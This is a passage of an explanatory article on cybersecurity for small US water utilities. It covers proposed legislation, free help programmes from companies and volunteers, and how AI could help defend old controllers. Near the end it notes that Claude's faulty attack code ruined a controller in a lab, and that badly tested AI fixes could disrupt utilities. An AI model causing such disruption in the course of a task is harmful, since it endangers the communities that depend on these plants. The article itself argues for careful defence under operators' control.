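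Congress has considered two main ways to fill the gap. One is to create a Water Risk and Resilience Organization, which would develop requirements for the sector. The National Association of Water Companies wants it to work like the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which helps regulate the power industry. ELR's *H.R. 2594* identifies Representative Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, as the bill's sponsor. He introduced it in April 2025, more than a year before the July attacks, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2594 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists it as still in committee.

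The other proposal is the Water Cyber Shield Act, which Democratic senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced in August 2026. It would let the EPA require utilities to fix weaknesses the agency identifies, and make large utilities undergo cybersecurity evaluations. The bill also proposes $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. Divided equally among the roughly 50,000 systems that Kramer and his co-authors count, this would be about $12,000 each. That would not pay for another employee, but it could pay for a contractor to find and secure a few connections.

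Willson reports that lawmakers' reluctance to burden the smallest systems has blocked minimum standards for most of two decades. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the responsible committee, called the July attacks "frightening" but argued that utilities need more resources. She has a point about Braham, which could not hire anyone just because a rule required it. But money alone doesn't make an owner look for a forgotten modem, and the utilities that most need help may not know to ask for it. A requirement to remove or protect exposed controllers, with paid help for small utilities, would address both problems. Schiff's office said he might try to attach his bill to a larger package before the end of the year. Supporters will have to reintroduce either bill if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

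In August, New York announced $9 million in grants that utilities can use for assessments and tests or for improvements such as firewalls and separate networks. Greig (2026) reports in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* that other states are also writing their own frameworks because federal efforts have stagnated.

### Free help, for a few

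Several organisations began offering free or subsidised help after the July attacks. On 31 August, the White House started Project Watershed 250 in Texas, a six-month pilot in which 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, help water utilities find and fix weaknesses (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). The White House had been developing the pilot for months before the attacks. It now plans to extend the pilot to other sectors (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House plans to take water cyber pilot into other sectors*).

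The National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers, opened the Water Watch Center in August. It pays security companies to monitor rural utilities and advise them. By November it was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*), but just over 100 systems had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). This arrangement suits small utilities well because someone else watches for alerts.

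In October, the consultancy Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute created a foundation that will give up to 500 water, electricity and gas utilities monitoring software, help with installing it, and training. Participants can stay indefinitely. The initial commitment is about $10 million in funding and services, or $20,000 per utility if all the places are filled (Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute, 2026). More than 50,000 utilities are small enough to qualify, so the first phase can reach at most 1% of them. Dragos also gains future customers and data from such a programme, but that does little harm to a utility that could never have afforded the software.

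The AI companies have promised larger sums. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces $1 billion worldwide in subsidised access to its models, training, technical support and partnerships. According to StateScoop, Anthropic had begun a smaller programme for state and local governments in June, with up to $15 million in credits for using Claude. In October it added a programme for industrial equipment, with 11 partners including Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Constantin reports that Anthropic had not said who would pay for the computing.

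Kramer and his co-authors call the Texas pilot well intentioned but say it doesn't address the underlying causes. The same is true of the other programmes. They can secure some sites and show which kinds of help work, but they rely on utilities to volunteer, and a utility must first know that it has a problem.

### What AI can do for old equipment

AI can do some of the work that small utilities lack the staff for. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects utilities to use its models to review old code, analyse suspicious activity, decide which weaknesses are most serious, and develop and test fixes. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, who thinks AI makes rare systems worth attacking, told Alspach that it also makes them worth defending. No company would build a security product for a system with only 12 copies,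 but AI agents could adapt protection to it.

Finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty, though. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the many flaws found through Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. At an industrial site, somebody still has to check that a flaw is real, write a fix that works on that model of controller, and find a time to install it. AI can speed up the first two tasks, but if installing the fix means stopping a town's pump for an afternoon, the site still has to wait until the town can do without it.

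Attackers can switch to a better AI model within months, much faster than owners can change equipment. A controller installed in 2026 and used until 2041 will face attackers using AI that its designers could not have tested it against.

Defenders have the lasting advantage of being able to ask the people who run the plant. An operator can tell an AI model which pump matters, whether a strange command was routine maintenance, and what would happen if a valve closed. An attacker has to work this out from stolen files. But Axios notes that many organisations need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems, and an AI model cannot use an operator's knowledge if the operator has no time to share it.

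Defensive AI can also cause the disruption it is meant to prevent. A badly tested fix could ruin a controller, just as Claude's faulty attack code did in Forescout's laboratory. Constantin says it is unclear how Anthropic's partners will test fixes without disrupting utilities. Experts told Alspach that the people who run industrial equipment should have a central role in deciding how to use AI on it, because they know what an interruption would do.

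For the next few years, AI will probably help small utilities most with work that leaves old equipment running. It could search network records for forgotten connections, compare a controller's program with a saved copy, or help a contractor configure a firewall. A controller too old to update can stay in service behind that firewall until the utility can afford to replace it.
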